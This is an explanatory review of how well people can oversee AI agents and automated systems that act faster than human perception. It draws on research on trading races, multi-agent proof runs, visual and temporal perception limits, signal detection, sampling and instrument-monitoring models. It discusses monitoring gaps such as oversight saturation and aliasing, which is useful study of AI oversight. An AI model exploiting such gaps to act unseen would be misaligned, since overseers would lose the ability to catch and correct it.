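# Human judgment of AI behavior that unfolds faster than people can perceive

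## Fast behavior and the kinds of judgment people are asked to make

A fast agent is an automated system whose individual actions, or stream of actions, are too quick for a person to follow as they happen. Trading programs race one another over a few millionths of a second, a car's control computer corrects the steering many times a second, and a thousand software agents working together can write more text in a minute than a person could read in a working week. People are still responsible for such systems. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee high-risk AI. An overseer is a person responsible for judging an agent's behavior, whether or not they can intervene. Overseers work through live monitoring, where they watch the agent act and have some power to stop or correct it, or through after-the-fact review, where they judge its behavior from records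 once it is over.

People had trouble judging fast events long before computers. For thousands of years they had watched horses gallop, and they could tell a gallop from a trot at a glance and say which horse had won, but they didn't know whether all four hooves ever leave the ground together. *Seeing slow and seeing fast* (Holcombe, 2009) recounts that the question stayed open until brief-exposure photography arrived in the 1870s. In June 1878 the photographer Eadweard Muybridge set twelve cameras beside a track in Palo Alto, with reported exposures of a thousandth of a second. His pictures showed that the hooves do leave the ground together, but when the legs are gathered under the body. Painters had mostly shown the legs stretched out to the front and back. Some viewers found the positions in the photographs so ungainly that they doubted the photographs were accurate.

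### Three ways of being too fast

A single event can be too brief to see. Some examples occur in an order book, an exchange's running list of offers to buy and sell. When news makes an offer out of date, several firms' programs rush to trade against it while its owner's program rushes to withdraw it. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, counted these races in nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from autumn 2015. The average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), and the races made up about a fifth of trading volume. In about 4% of them, the winning message reached the exchange slightly after the losing one because of small random delays in the exchange's computers, so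 "first" can mean either first to arrive or first to be processed. Ordinary order-book data don't show these races because they leave out failed attempts.

Newer figures from Chicago show even shorter intervals. Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, followed one futures contract on the CME exchange from January 2025 to February 2026. The matching engine, the computer that pairs buyers with sellers, often processed consecutive transactions a fraction of a microsecond apart. But the exchange's public data feed sends at most one packet about every 7.5 microseconds. Observers therefore receive a burst of transactions as evenly spaced packets and have to read the original timing from the time stamps inside them.

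A stream of AI actions can also be too dense to follow even when each action is slow enough to read. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a run in which 1,000 agents built on one of Anthropic's language models wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, with no researcher steering them. The agents produced roughly 2 billion tokens (word fragments), or about 19,000 a second. Assuming three words for every four tokens, a person reading 240 words a minute would need about 50 working years to read it all. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) describes a larger run, with 10,000 agents working for 88 hours.

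*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) says that a person may be able to supervise one agent in detail but not hundreds, and treats the problem as one of dividing scarce attention. A person who wants to read everything probably can't keep up with even one agent, since each agent in the Anthropic run averaged about 19 tokens a second, three or four times reading speed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents work faster than people can check them, and warns that it can set in long before any visible failure. Anthropic gave much of the monitoring to software. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed the agents' actions offline.

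A person may clearly see what a vehicle controller does and still have no time to respond. Suppose a car traveling at 30 meters a second (108 km/h) steers toward a barrier 15 meters away. The person in the driver's seat sees the swerve and has only one event to follow, but the car will crash in half a second, and a driver who was not expecting it will have done little or nothing by then. Software agents can also cause harm before anyone can respond, even without physical speed, and a stop button can't undo an action already taken. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that emergency stops and rollbacks may fail against agents whose actions are irreversible.

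These difficulties can occur together, as they do when a market price collapses and recovers within a second or so, but they need different remedies. Slow-motion replay helps when an event was too brief. It makes a stream that was too dense even harder to review, because it adds to the hours the reviewer has to watch. Replaying a crash that has already happened can only inform the next design. Protection against the crash itself has to be in place beforehand, as a limit or a pause triggered automatically by a preset rule.

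### From microseconds to minutes

According to *When Finance Meets Physics* (2014), light takes just under 4 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to travel from the futures market in Chicago to the stock markets of the New York area, so distance alone prevents any overseer or safety program at one end from reacting sooner to an event at the other.

| Duration | Machines and signals | People | Source |
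|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 microsecond | One transaction follows another in a burst at CME | Two events this close look simultaneous | Maciejewski |
| 5–10 microseconds | Winning margin in the most common London race | The same | Aquilina and colleagues |
| 4–5 milliseconds | Light goes from Chicago to New Jersey | A single flash this short is visible if its contrast is high | *When Finance Meets Physics*; Holcombe |
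| 10 milliseconds | A fluorescent lamp completes one flicker at 100 a second | The light looks steady | Holcombe |
| 20 milliseconds or more | A car at 30 m/s moves 60 cm | Vision averages what falls within this interval | Holcombe |
| About 250 milliseconds | The same car moves 7.5 m | Shortest full cycle at which viewers can pair many kinds of alternating features | Holcombe |
| 1 second | 1,000 agents write about 19,000 tokens | A person reads about four words | Martin and colleagues, with the reading speed assumed above |
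| 1 minute | The agents write over a million tokens; one race occurs per FTSE 100 stock | A person reads about 240 words | Martin and colleagues; Aquilina and colleagues |

The CME feed can send more than 30,000 packets in the quarter of a second that people need for some simple visual comparisons. The rows for flashes and flicker show that there is no single limit on how fast people can see. People can see a single 5-millisecond flash, but a lamp that brightens and dims every 10 milliseconds looks constant to them.

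### Four things an overseer may have to do

*Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) reports that researchers expect overseers to detect failures, identify unsafe states, flag inaccurate outputs, take over manual control and stop the system. These tasks require different abilities. An overseer may have to detect that something happened, understand what it was, intervene, or judge whether it was good, safe or intended, and a person who can do one of these may fail at another.

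Holcombe describes a case in which people can see fast changes but struggle to judge how they relate. Two striped patches sit side by side, each flipping between a leftward and a rightward tilt. At a few flips a second, anyone can say whether the patches tilt the same way. At 8 to 12 frames a second, viewers still see the flicker and can identify both tilts, but find it difficult or impossible to say whether the patches match. With software agents, an overseer has to relate events that are spread over hours. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), supervising even one agent means keeping an accurate mental model of a large and mixed stream of information. An overseer can notice every alert in such a stream without knowing what the agent is doing.

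Understanding an AI system's behavior and intervening in it are separate tasks. A person can press a stop button because a light turned red without knowing why it did, then work out the cause a week later, when nothing remains to stop. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give monitoring and intervention separate preconditions. Monitoring requires that the relevant cues be available in time and that the overseer notice them and interpret them correctly. Intervention requires that the overseer have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and that some workable action exist. The researchers also distinguish real-time oversight, which tries to halt or correct a single output before it does harm, from slower work on data gathered over days or weeks, which tries to prevent the next harm. They acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many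 interacting agents.

Judging an action requires a standard, which detection alone does not supply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the point that a person who monitors a system and steps in only on exceptions needs a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones. For example, it is easy to spot a trading program that suddenly sells ten times its normal volume, but the volume alone does not show whether the program has malfunctioned or responded sensibly to news.

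Behavior can also have a good outcome without being safe or intended. Suppose a car swerves around a dog and nobody is hurt. The outcome was good, but the maneuver was unsafe if the car passed within a few inches of a cyclist, and unintended if its designers meant it to brake in such cases. The Fermat run shows that a result can be easy to judge even when nobody can follow the process that produced it. The proof-checking software could establish that the proof was correct without any person following the 28.7 hours of work, but it could not establish whether the agents had kept within their permissions.

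### Hits, false alarms and base rates

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, a framework from psychology that scores a watcher on two kinds of error. A miss is failing to flag a real fault, and a false alarm is flagging a fault where there is none. Correctly flagging a real fault is a hit. How reliable a flag is also depends on the base rate, the share of actions that are faulty.

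Take an overseer who flags 90% of real faults and 5% of sound actions, and who reviews 100,000 actions:

| Base rate | Real faults | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50,000 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 9 | 1 | about 5,000 | 0.2% |

The overseer is equally skilled in every row. With base rate *b*, hit rate *h* and false alarm rate *f*, the share of flags that are real is *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*), so as *b* shrinks, false alarms come to outnumber correct flags. Accuracy is misleading here. In the bottom row, someone who never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time, while the overseer, who catches nine faults in ten, would be right 95% of the time.

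Fast agents make this worse because they produce so many events. FTSE 100 stocks averaged 537 races each per day in 2015, or about 54,000 in total. A reviewer with a 5% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 2,700 of them, and checking those at two minutes each would take 90 hours for each day of trading.

Overseers can also trade misses for false alarms, or the reverse, without getting any better at telling good work from bad. They do this by shifting their criterion, which is psychologists' term for the amount of evidence a person requires before flagging something. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), language models acted as overseers and checked work that was half correct and half flawed. Per 1,000 items, they missed 7 flaws and rejected 195 sound pieces when they had no record of how the work was done. With a detailed record, they missed no flaws but rejected 300 sound pieces. They caught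 7 more flaws and raised 105 more false alarms, so the detailed record is worth using only if a miss does more than about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. Human overseers might well respond differently to the same records, but their misses and false alarms would have to be weighed in the same way.

### How often a record has to look

After-the-fact review can only be as good as the record, and a record made by sampling at intervals can show false patterns if the samples are too far apart. Shannon (1949) showed in *Communication in the Presence of Noise* that if a signal contains no frequency higher than W cycles a second (a cycle is one full movement up and back down), samples spaced 1/(2W) seconds apart, or 2W samples a second, determine it completely. His informal reason was that such a signal cannot move to a substantially new value in less than half a cycle of its highest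 frequency. In practice engineers sample somewhat faster, because samples taken at exactly twice the frequency of a wave could all fall where it crosses zero, making it seem flat.

Suppose a trading program's holdings swing from bought to sold and back 11 times in ten seconds, while the overseer's screen refreshes once a second. The screen would need to refresh at least 2.2 times a second to capture swings that occur 1.1 times a second. Instead, it shows a single gentle swing lasting the whole ten seconds. The display looks normal, so an overseer could write a sensible report about a slow drift that never occurred. Engineers call this effect aliasing, and it also makes wagon wheels in films sometimes appear to turn backward.

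The theorem assumes that there is a ceiling, W, but sudden events have none. An order that a program places and cancels between two refreshes never appears on the screen, and a faster refresh only lowers the chance of missing it. Logging every event with its time is safer, but somebody still has to choose which events count. The London order-book data, for example, omit the losers.

When a wheel turns too fast, a person looking straight at it mostly sees a blur, whereas a camera that samples too slowly can show it turning backward. According to Holcombe, the eye works more or less continuously rather than taking frames as a camera does. It averages over 20 milliseconds or longer, which is why the lamp in the table above looks steady.

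## What human perception can resolve in time

People also fail at some judgments about changes many times slower than a fluorescent lamp's flicker. Holcombe describes a field of dots that drifts left and right, switching between black and white each time it reverses. When the dots reverse about every 200 milliseconds, many viewers easily see both directions and both colors but find it hard to say whether the dots are white when they move left or when they move right.

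Temporal resolution is the shortest interval at which a person can still make a given judgment correctly, and it varies with the judgment. The published measurements Holcombe gathered fell into a fast cluster and a slow cluster, with a large gap between them.

### Fast judgments and slow ones

People can detect flicker at higher rates than they can judge motion, boundaries or pairings of color and tilt. On an ordinary computer screen, they usually see flicker up to at least 50 cycles a second. They can tell which way a striped pattern is moving when 30 of its bright stripes pass each point every second. They can also see the boundary between two fields of dots that alternate between black and white at 30 cycles a second, as long as one field is white while the other is black. At about 20 cycles a second, people can still tell which color goes with which tilt if both belong to the same patch.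 For example, they can distinguish a red right-tilted patch alternating with a green left-tilted one from a green right-tilted patch alternating with a red left-tilted one.

Most of the slow judgments involve relating one thing to another. Viewers can match a color to a shape in a different place only below about 3 cycles a second. They stop noticing changes in an object's direction or speed when the changes come faster than several a second. Recognizing words is also slow. If "jump" and "pink" alternate quickly in the same spot, they look the same as "junk" and "pimp" alternating, because the letters of each pair blend into the same image. Viewers fail to match sights to sounds above about 4 cycles a second, so an overseer could easily link a beep to the wrong change on a rapidly changing screen.

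Film projection relies on the gap between the clusters. A film has 24 pictures a second, and audiences would find flicker at that rate annoying, so projectors flash each picture twice. At 48 flashes a second, the flicker is nearly invisible. Every moving object then appears twice in the same place before it jumps to the next, but viewers don't notice the stutter because most visual judgments are too slow to detect it. An animated display of a fast agent can look smooth and complete for the same reason, even if the agent took dozens of actions between pictures.

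Holcombe's explanation is that the early visual cortex has specialized detectors for a few things, such as motion and edges, with copies covering the whole visual field. Everything else depends on central processing, which can make almost any judgment but works slowly and on only one or a few objects at a time.

He leaves open whether the two clusters are separate. Flicker between two equally bright colors commonly disappears above about 25 cycles a second, half the limit for black and white. People can tell whether two striped patches have the same tilt at up to 8 cycles a second if the patches touch, but only up to 4 or 5 if they are a few degrees apart. (A thumb at arm's length covers about two degrees.) Someone designing an overseer's screen could therefore make some comparisons easier by putting the two readouts next to each other.

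### Why a single flash is visible

People can see a 5-millisecond flash, even though they can't follow a sequence whose steps last 50 milliseconds each. Holcombe explains this by averaging. Suppose some part of the visual system averages light over 100 milliseconds. A 5-millisecond flash ten times as bright as its background raises that average by 45%, which is easy to notice. But if a patch switches between red and green every 5 milliseconds, any 100-millisecond window contains 50 milliseconds of each color, so the average stays the same and the patch looks like a steady mixture.

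Information about order is lost in the same way. If a red flash and a green flash occur at the same spot within one window, the average is the same in either order. The viewer may know that something flashed but have no information about which color came first.

Akyürek and Wijnja (2019), in *Between one event and two*, give rough figures for three tasks. People can see a stimulus that lasts one millisecond. They need just under 100 milliseconds to judge accurately how long a stimulus lasted. Stimuli up to 250 milliseconds apart tend to look like parts of one event.

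Their own experiment used a task in which this merging helps. Twenty-six people looked at two displays in quick succession, each of which filled 12 squares of an invisible five-by-five grid. One square stayed empty in both, and the viewers had to find it. Comparing separate memories of the two displays is extremely difficult, but a viewer who sees them merged can look for the hole. Viewers found it 64% of the time when the first display lasted 40 milliseconds, compared with 4% for guessing. When the first display lasted 100 milliseconds, the displays merged less often and viewers found the hole 46% of the time. Contrast had a larger effect than duration, with viewers finding the hole 71% of the time when the first display was faint and 28% when the second was. There is no fixed interval beyond which two actions by an agent will look separate, because the interval needed depends partly on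 how the screen draws them.

### Converting hertz to state duration

Published limits are hard to compare because some researchers count hertz in full cycles, from red to green and back to red, while others count every switch. A patch that changes color every 100 milliseconds runs at 5 hertz by the first method and 10 hertz by the second. State duration, the time one distinguishable situation lasts before the next replaces it, avoids the problem. It equals 1,000/(2*f*) milliseconds for *f* full cycles a second and 1,000/*f* milliseconds for *f* switches a second.

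| Judgment | Published limit | What the researchers counted | State duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing black-and-white flicker | 50 Hz or more | Full cycles | 10 ms or less |
| Direction of motion; edges | 30 Hz | Full cycles | 17 ms |
| Color with tilt, same patch, repeating | 20 Hz | Full cycles | 25 ms |
| Same or different tilt, patches apart | 4–5 Hz | Full cycles | 100–125 ms |
| Color with tilt, separate places: guessing | 7.5 Hz | Switches | 133 ms |
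| Color with shape, separate places | 3 Hz | Full cycles | 167 ms |
| Color with direction of motion | 5 Hz | Switches | 200 ms |

All the limits come from Holcombe except the 7.5 Hz, which comes from an experiment in *Neural limits of temporal feature binding in human visual cortex* (Schönemann, Merkel and colleagues, 2026). Holcombe doesn't always say whether he is counting full cycles. The row for separated patches assumes he is, because that fits his remark that people struggle with the task at 8 to 12 frames a second.

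The limits of 3 and 7.5 hertz for pairing features in separate places are closer than they seem, because each state lasts 167 milliseconds at the first limit and 133 at the second. Some of the remaining difference may arise because people can still do the task at 167 milliseconds but are guessing at 133.

### How long the brain needs to pair two features

Schönemann and colleagues showed 120 people a circle split into two halves. The top half switched between red and green, while the stripes in the bottom half switched between a left and a right tilt. Each trial began at ten switches a second and slowed every two seconds until the viewer pressed a button and reported which tilt went with which color. Most answers came at 4 to 5 switches a second, when each state lasted 200 to 250 milliseconds, and more than 75% of those answers were correct. When states lasted about 133 milliseconds or less,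 people who answered did no better than chance.

The researchers then recorded the magnetic fields produced by brain activity in 45 of these people while they did the task at fixed speeds. Each switch triggered activity in the early visual cortex and then, at around 85 milliseconds, in areas further along the visual pathway. A second wave in the early visual cortex, which the researchers attribute to feedback from the later areas, peaked at about 120 milliseconds on average and ended by about 150. The peak came at just under 100 milliseconds in some people and at about 150 in others. Each person's peak time hardly changed when the display sped up, so at high speeds the feedback from one state continued into the next. Accuracy dropped to chance at about the point where states became too short for the feedback to finish.

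This fits the idea that each state has to last long enough for one round trip through the visual cortex, but it doesn't prove it. The researchers didn't interrupt the feedback to see whether people would then fail. Shorter states also make the task harder in general, so accuracy would have fallen as the states became too short for the feedback, even if feedback played no role. Differences between people would be better evidence. One viewer whose feedback mostly fitted into the shortest states did beat chance at that speed, but only narrowly, with 64% correct against a cutoff of 62.5%.

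The second wave also depended partly on attention. When eleven people viewed the same displays but watched for a cross in the center to dim, the wave was 60% as strong as when they tried to pair the features.

The task was easier than watching a real agent because the same two pairings kept repeating. The second wave grew stronger over the first several switches of a trial, which suggests that viewers built up their answer over repetitions. Schönemann and colleagues say it is unclear whether attention would help in the same way if the pairings varied at random.

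Repetition probably also explains the table's figure of 25 milliseconds for pairing a color and a tilt in the same patch. *Feature binding is slow* (2024) describes three experiments that varied how many times the display repeated. If people could pair the features that fast, one very short cycle should have been enough. The paper concludes that the pairing is slow, and that viewers in the earlier experiments could have combined information from many cycles.

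Ishaq and Goddard (2026), in *Attention biases the appearance of rapidly alternating stimuli*, tested a related explanation. When two images alternate at 7.5 full cycles a second, with each presentation lasting 67 milliseconds, people see two overlapping transparent surfaces. A viewer could attend to one surface and identify its color and tilt together, without having to pick out any single presentation.

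In the first experiment, 28 people watched two colored images alternate, one of which contained the silhouette of an object. Each image was on the screen half the time, but the one with the silhouette seemed to be there about 56% of the time. This result supports the idea that people attended to one surface, although the experiment didn't test pairing directly. It also suggests that overseers could overestimate how long an agent spends in the more eye-catching of two states.

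When an agent takes each action only once, the viewer has no repetitions to combine. The limit of 25 milliseconds is then much too optimistic, and even the limits for features in separate places may be too optimistic.

### Recognizing what appeared

People can recognize a picture faster than they can pair a color with a tilt. In *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture*, Potter, Wyble and colleagues (2013) showed people six photographs in a row for 13, 27, 53 or 80 milliseconds each. (RSVP stands for rapid serial visual presentation, which means showing items one after another in the same place.) Viewers read a description, such as a bear catching fish, and said whether any of the pictures had matched it. Sixteen people read the description before the pictures, and another sixteen read it only afterwards. Both groups did better than chance at every duration, including 13 milliseconds.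 A second experiment extended the method to twelve pictures.

After each sequence that contained the target, viewers chose between two photographs that both fitted the description. They picked the right one 73% of the time when they had said they saw the target, and did no better than chance when they had missed it.

The 13-millisecond figure depends on each photograph erasing the visual trace of the one before, an effect psychologists call masking. Without good masking, part of a picture can persist in the visual system for 200 to 300 milliseconds, and a photograph with a large area of empty sky doesn't mask much. When other psychologists repeated the experiment with photographs, 16 viewers again beat chance at 13 milliseconds. When dense patterns of colored lines came before and after the target instead, a different group of 16 did no better than chance at 13 or 27 milliseconds but beat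 chance at 53.

For overseers, 53 milliseconds is the safer figure, because an agent's successive screens, full of text and sharp edges, probably mask one another more like the colored lines than like photographs of sky. The viewers also knew what to look for or were told right afterwards, so neither version of the experiment shows that people can describe every picture in a sequence shown at that speed.

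Picking out several objects takes longer than detecting that something is there. In *The temporal window of individuation limits visual capacity*, Wutz and Melcher (2014) showed viewers random lines, then added small crosses among them after a varying delay. A delay of 25 milliseconds was enough for viewers to reliably detect that crosses had appeared. To say how many there were, they needed a delay of about 25 milliseconds for one cross, 50 for two and 100 for four. Beyond about four objects, people have to count one by one or estimate.

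Reading is slower still. *Perceptual and Cognitive Factors Imposing "Speed Limits" on Reading Rate* reports a median reading speed of about 470 words a minute, or one word every 128 milliseconds, in studies that flash words one at a time with a mask. That is almost twice an ordinary reading speed, but a little over half the speed at which each agent wrote in Anthropic's Fermat run.

Processing one item can also make people miss the next, an effect called the attentional blink. In experiments where people have to process two items shown at different times, they often miss the second if it comes soon after the first. Holcombe says the effect lasts substantially longer than even the slowest perceptual limit. It occurs only when the viewer has to do something with the first item, so an overseer working out one warning is especially likely to miss another that comes right after it.

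### Reaction time

Reaction time is the time from a signal to the start of a person's response. It is shortest when there is only one signal and one response, such as pressing a button when a lamp lights up. If there are several lamps with a button for each, the response takes longer because the person also has to choose a button.

In 1952 the psychologist William Hick tested people with two to ten lamps. As Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, recount, reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Hick's formula is

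*RT* = *K* log₂(*n* + 1),

where *n* is the number of equally likely signals and *K* is the time a person needs for each bit. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that no signal has come yet. Zheng and Meister put the rate in such experiments at about 5 bits a second, so *K* is about 200 milliseconds. The formula then gives 200 milliseconds for one lamp, about 320 for two, 460 for four and 630 for eight. Doubling the number of options adds less than 200 milliseconds each time, so a panel with eight buttons is slower than one with two, but not four times as slow.

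A year later Ray Hyman expressed the rule in terms of information, which also covers signals that aren't equally likely:

*RT* = *a* + *bH*, with *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

Here *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each person, *p* is the probability of each signal, and *H*, the entropy, is the average uncertainty in bits. With eight equally likely signals, *H* is 3 bits. If one signal comes up 90% of the time and the other seven share the rest equally, *H* is only about 0.75 bits, so the average reaction is faster. For an overseer, the common signal is usually that all is well, so the average reaction can be fast even when reactions to the rare fault are slow.

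Response time also depends on the type of response. Potter and colleagues cite experiments in which people responded when a photograph contained an animal, and the fastest reliable responses took just under 300 milliseconds. When people only had to move their eyes toward whichever of two pictures showed a face, some did it in 100 milliseconds. All of these people were expecting a picture and knew how to respond to it.

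### Ten bits a second

Reaction time describes a single response. For continuous tasks, Zheng and Meister estimate that people can process about 10 bits of information a second.

Their main example is a skilled typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which makes 10 bits a second. A small difference in how hard the typist hits a key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. In general they calculate

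*I* = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*C*),

where *H*(*A*) is the entropy of all the person's possible actions and *H*(*A*|*C*) is the part that stays unpredictable even to someone who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. The second term is noise. For a typist who makes no mistakes it is zero.

Rates in games are similar. The best Tetris players reach about 7 bits a second. A professional player of the strategy game StarCraft can make 1,000 actions a minute in an intense battle, which is less than 17 bits a second even if every action carries 1 bit. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second, 100 million times as much as people act on.

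The figure of 10 bits a second is only an order of magnitude. Zheng and Meister's own list runs from about 5 for memorizing binary digits to 28–45 for reading, 39 for speech and 30–50 for recognizing objects. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes the figure as contested and puts the part of human thought that handles one thing at a time at tens of bits a second.

Another objection is to what the estimate leaves out. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, calls the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", but says that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) also stresses that the estimate counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task. This objection matters less for overseers because judging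 an agent's behavior is a conscious task with a definite outcome.

The estimate cannot be converted into a number of verdicts per second. Suppose an overseer passes or flags each action, and 1 in 100 is faulty. Each verdict then carries at most 0.08 bits, so a limit of 10 bits a second would allow more than 120 verdicts a second, which is faster than anyone could work. Most of the effort goes into taking in the action and its context, and the verdict contains almost none of that information.

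### An example with ten actions a second

Suppose an agent flies two drones, which appear on the overseer's screen as icons several centimeters apart. The agent sends a command to both drones ten times a second. The left icon is red while its drone climbs and green while it descends. The right icon is an arrow that tilts left or right as its drone turns. Each state lasts 100 milliseconds. For safety, the left drone must never climb while the right one turns left, and the overseer has to say whether the agent followed that rule.

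The overseer would easily see that both icons keep changing, that the colors are red and green, and that the arrow tilts both ways. They would notice if one icon froze for a second. They would also have a good chance of spotting a warning triangle that replaced the arrow for a single command, especially if they knew to look for one, because the triangle would be visible for 100 milliseconds, nearly twice the 53 milliseconds at which people recognized pictures shown between dense masks.

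But the overseer couldn't tell whether the agent broke the rule, because that depends on which color went with which tilt. People in Schönemann and colleagues' experiment were already guessing at the pairing when each state lasted 133 milliseconds. The overseer would see red, green, left and right without knowing which belonged together, even if the agent just alternated between two combinations and broke the rule five times a second for a whole minute.

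If the commands varied and the overseer tried to read the arrow's tilt at the moment the left icon turned red, they could easily report the tilt from the command before or after. *Attention and feature binding in the temporal domain* describes the same kind of error in people who look for a red digit in a rapid stream of gray ones and often report a neighboring digit instead. Because of the attentional blink, the overseer might also miss a second warning triangle that appeared a few commands after the first.

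The overseer couldn't write down the whole sequence either. With four equally likely combinations, each command carries 2 bits, so the agent produces 20 bits a second, twice what Zheng and Meister estimate a person can handle. If the agent strictly alternated between two combinations, the sequence would contain almost no new information, but the overseer still couldn't tell which two they were.

Playing a recording at half speed would stretch each state to 200 milliseconds, long enough for many people to pair the features if the combinations repeat. During the flight itself, software could check the rule and show a large symbol whenever the left drone climbed while the right one turned left. The overseer would then only have to detect the symbol, which is possible at 100 milliseconds, but they would still be too late to stop that command. If their simple reaction time were 200 milliseconds,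 the agent would send about two more commands before they began to press a stop button, and about three more if they first had to choose which drone to stop.

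## Watching live: attention, alertness and the time to take over

The overseer in the drone example had only two icons to watch and no other task. Most live monitoring involves many more readings, and people can look closely at only one at a time. In the 1950s and 1960s John Senders, who studied how people operate aircraft and other machines, worked out how much visual attention a panel of instruments requires.

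### How many dials one person can watch

Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, started from Shannon's sampling theorem. By that rule, an observer who wants to know at all times where a dial's pointer is has to look at it 2*W* times a second, where *W* is the highest frequency in its movement, or its bandwidth. If each look at dial *i* lasts *dᵢ* seconds, the dial takes up a share 2*Wᵢdᵢ* of the observer's time. The observer can keep up with the whole panel only if

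Σ 2*Wᵢdᵢ* ≤ 1.

The length of a look depends on how precisely the observer has to read the dial. Senders and colleagues used

*dᵢ* = *K* log₂(*Aᵢ*/*Eᵢ*) + *C*,

where *Aᵢ* is the typical size of the pointer's swings, *Eᵢ* is the error the observer can tolerate, *K* is the time needed for each bit, and *C* is a fixed cost for moving the eyes and taking even the briefest look. Halving the tolerated error lengthens every look by *K* seconds. Looking more often than 2*W* times a second wastes time, because each look brings less new information but still costs *C*.

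Here is the calculation for six dials that Senders used in his experiments, assuming that every look takes 0.4 seconds:

| Bandwidth (cycles a second) | Looks needed each second | Share of the observer's time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 4% |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 10% |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 16% |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 26% |
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 38% |
| All six | 2.40 | 96% |

The panel barely fits. A designer who wants to add a seventh dial can calculate its share in the same way, but only a very slow dial would fit here.

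A single fast signal can exceed the limit on its own. If each look takes 0.4 seconds, a dial that changes at 1.25 cycles a second takes up all of the observer's time. The left drone's icon went through five cycles a second when it alternated between red and green, so it would need at least ten looks, or four seconds of looking, every second. An overseer who stared only at that icon would not have to move their eyes, but would still need time to take in each reading.

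Even a panel that fits on paper can be too much, because two dials may need a look at the same moment and one of them has to wait. Senders and colleagues therefore compared the instruments to customers in a queue with one server. In the simplest textbook queue, where both the demands and the looking times vary at random, the average wait is

*du*/(1 − *u*),

where *u* is the share of time the observer is busy. With looks of 0.4 seconds, the average wait is 0.4 seconds for an observer who is busy half the time and 9.6 seconds for one who is busy 96% of the time. Real observers can plan some of their looks, which shortens the waits, but an overseer with almost no spare time will often be late.

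### Where people actually look

Senders tested his prediction on only a few people. In one experiment, five students watched four dials for an hour a day for 30 days. They looked more often at the faster dials, by 2.44 more looks per second for each extra cycle per second of bandwidth, a little more than the predicted 2. When five other students watched the six dials in the table, the increase was only 0.61.

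In *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker. The students watched seven 90-second videos and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a marked threshold. The result was almost the same as Senders's, with a slope of about 0.6 on top of a baseline of about 0.2 looks a second for every dial. The fastest dial therefore got about half the looks it needed, and the slowest got more than three times what it needed.

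The students caught 48% of the crossings in their first video and 51% in their last. Even these rates may overstate how many crossings they noticed. Eisma and colleagues counted a press as a hit if it came within half a second before or after a crossing, and there was about one crossing a second, so someone who pressed at random would have scored a fair number of hits. The scoring could also miss crossings that students noticed, since a student who saw one but pressed 0.6 seconds later got no credit.

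Part of the mismatch arises because the model describes a harder task than the students had. Someone who has to know a pointer's position at every moment needs 2*W* looks a second, or *W* if they can also read its speed. The students only had to notice crossings. Senders and colleagues recognized that most real observers do this easier task, which they called check-reading, and proposed another model for it in which the time until the next look depends on what the observer saw last.

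In this model, the observer looks again when the chance that the pointer is past its limit has risen to some tolerable level. Suppose the pointer varies around zero with standard deviation *σ*, the limit is *L*, and the observer last saw the pointer at *Y*. After *t* seconds the best guess of its position is *r*(*t*)*Y*, where *r*(*t*) is the correlation between positions *t* seconds apart, and the uncertainty around that guess is *σ*√(1 − *r*(*t*)²). The observer should look again when

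(*L* − *r*(*t*)*Y*) / (*σ*√(1 − *r*(*t*)²)) = *n*,

where *n* sets the tolerable risk. For a risk of 1%, *n* is about 2.33. Take a limit at two standard deviations and a correlation that fades exponentially, falling to 37% after ten seconds. If the pointer was at zero, the observer can wait 6.7 seconds. If it was halfway to the limit, they should look again after 1.3 seconds.

Eisma, Hancock and de Winter (2020), in *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior*, call this the conditional sampling model, as distinct from the periodic model behind the table. The eye-tracking data fit the conditional model better. The students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away, and they also tended to look at fast-moving pointers. With almost no training, they matched the results of Senders's students, who had practiced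 for at least ten hours, so they were probably responding to what the pointers were doing rather than to what they had learned about each dial.

But a fast-moving pointer can draw someone's gaze to a dial only if they notice the movement before looking. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, tested whether people notice it in their peripheral vision. They showed the same videos, shortened to a minute, to 33 students. In half the trials, the students could see only a circle, slightly larger than one dial, around the point where they were looking. In those trials, hits fell from 47% to 31%, and the students looked almost equally at the fast and slow dials. They also pressed the bar by mistake about half as often, so some of the lost hits came from greater caution rather than poorer vision.

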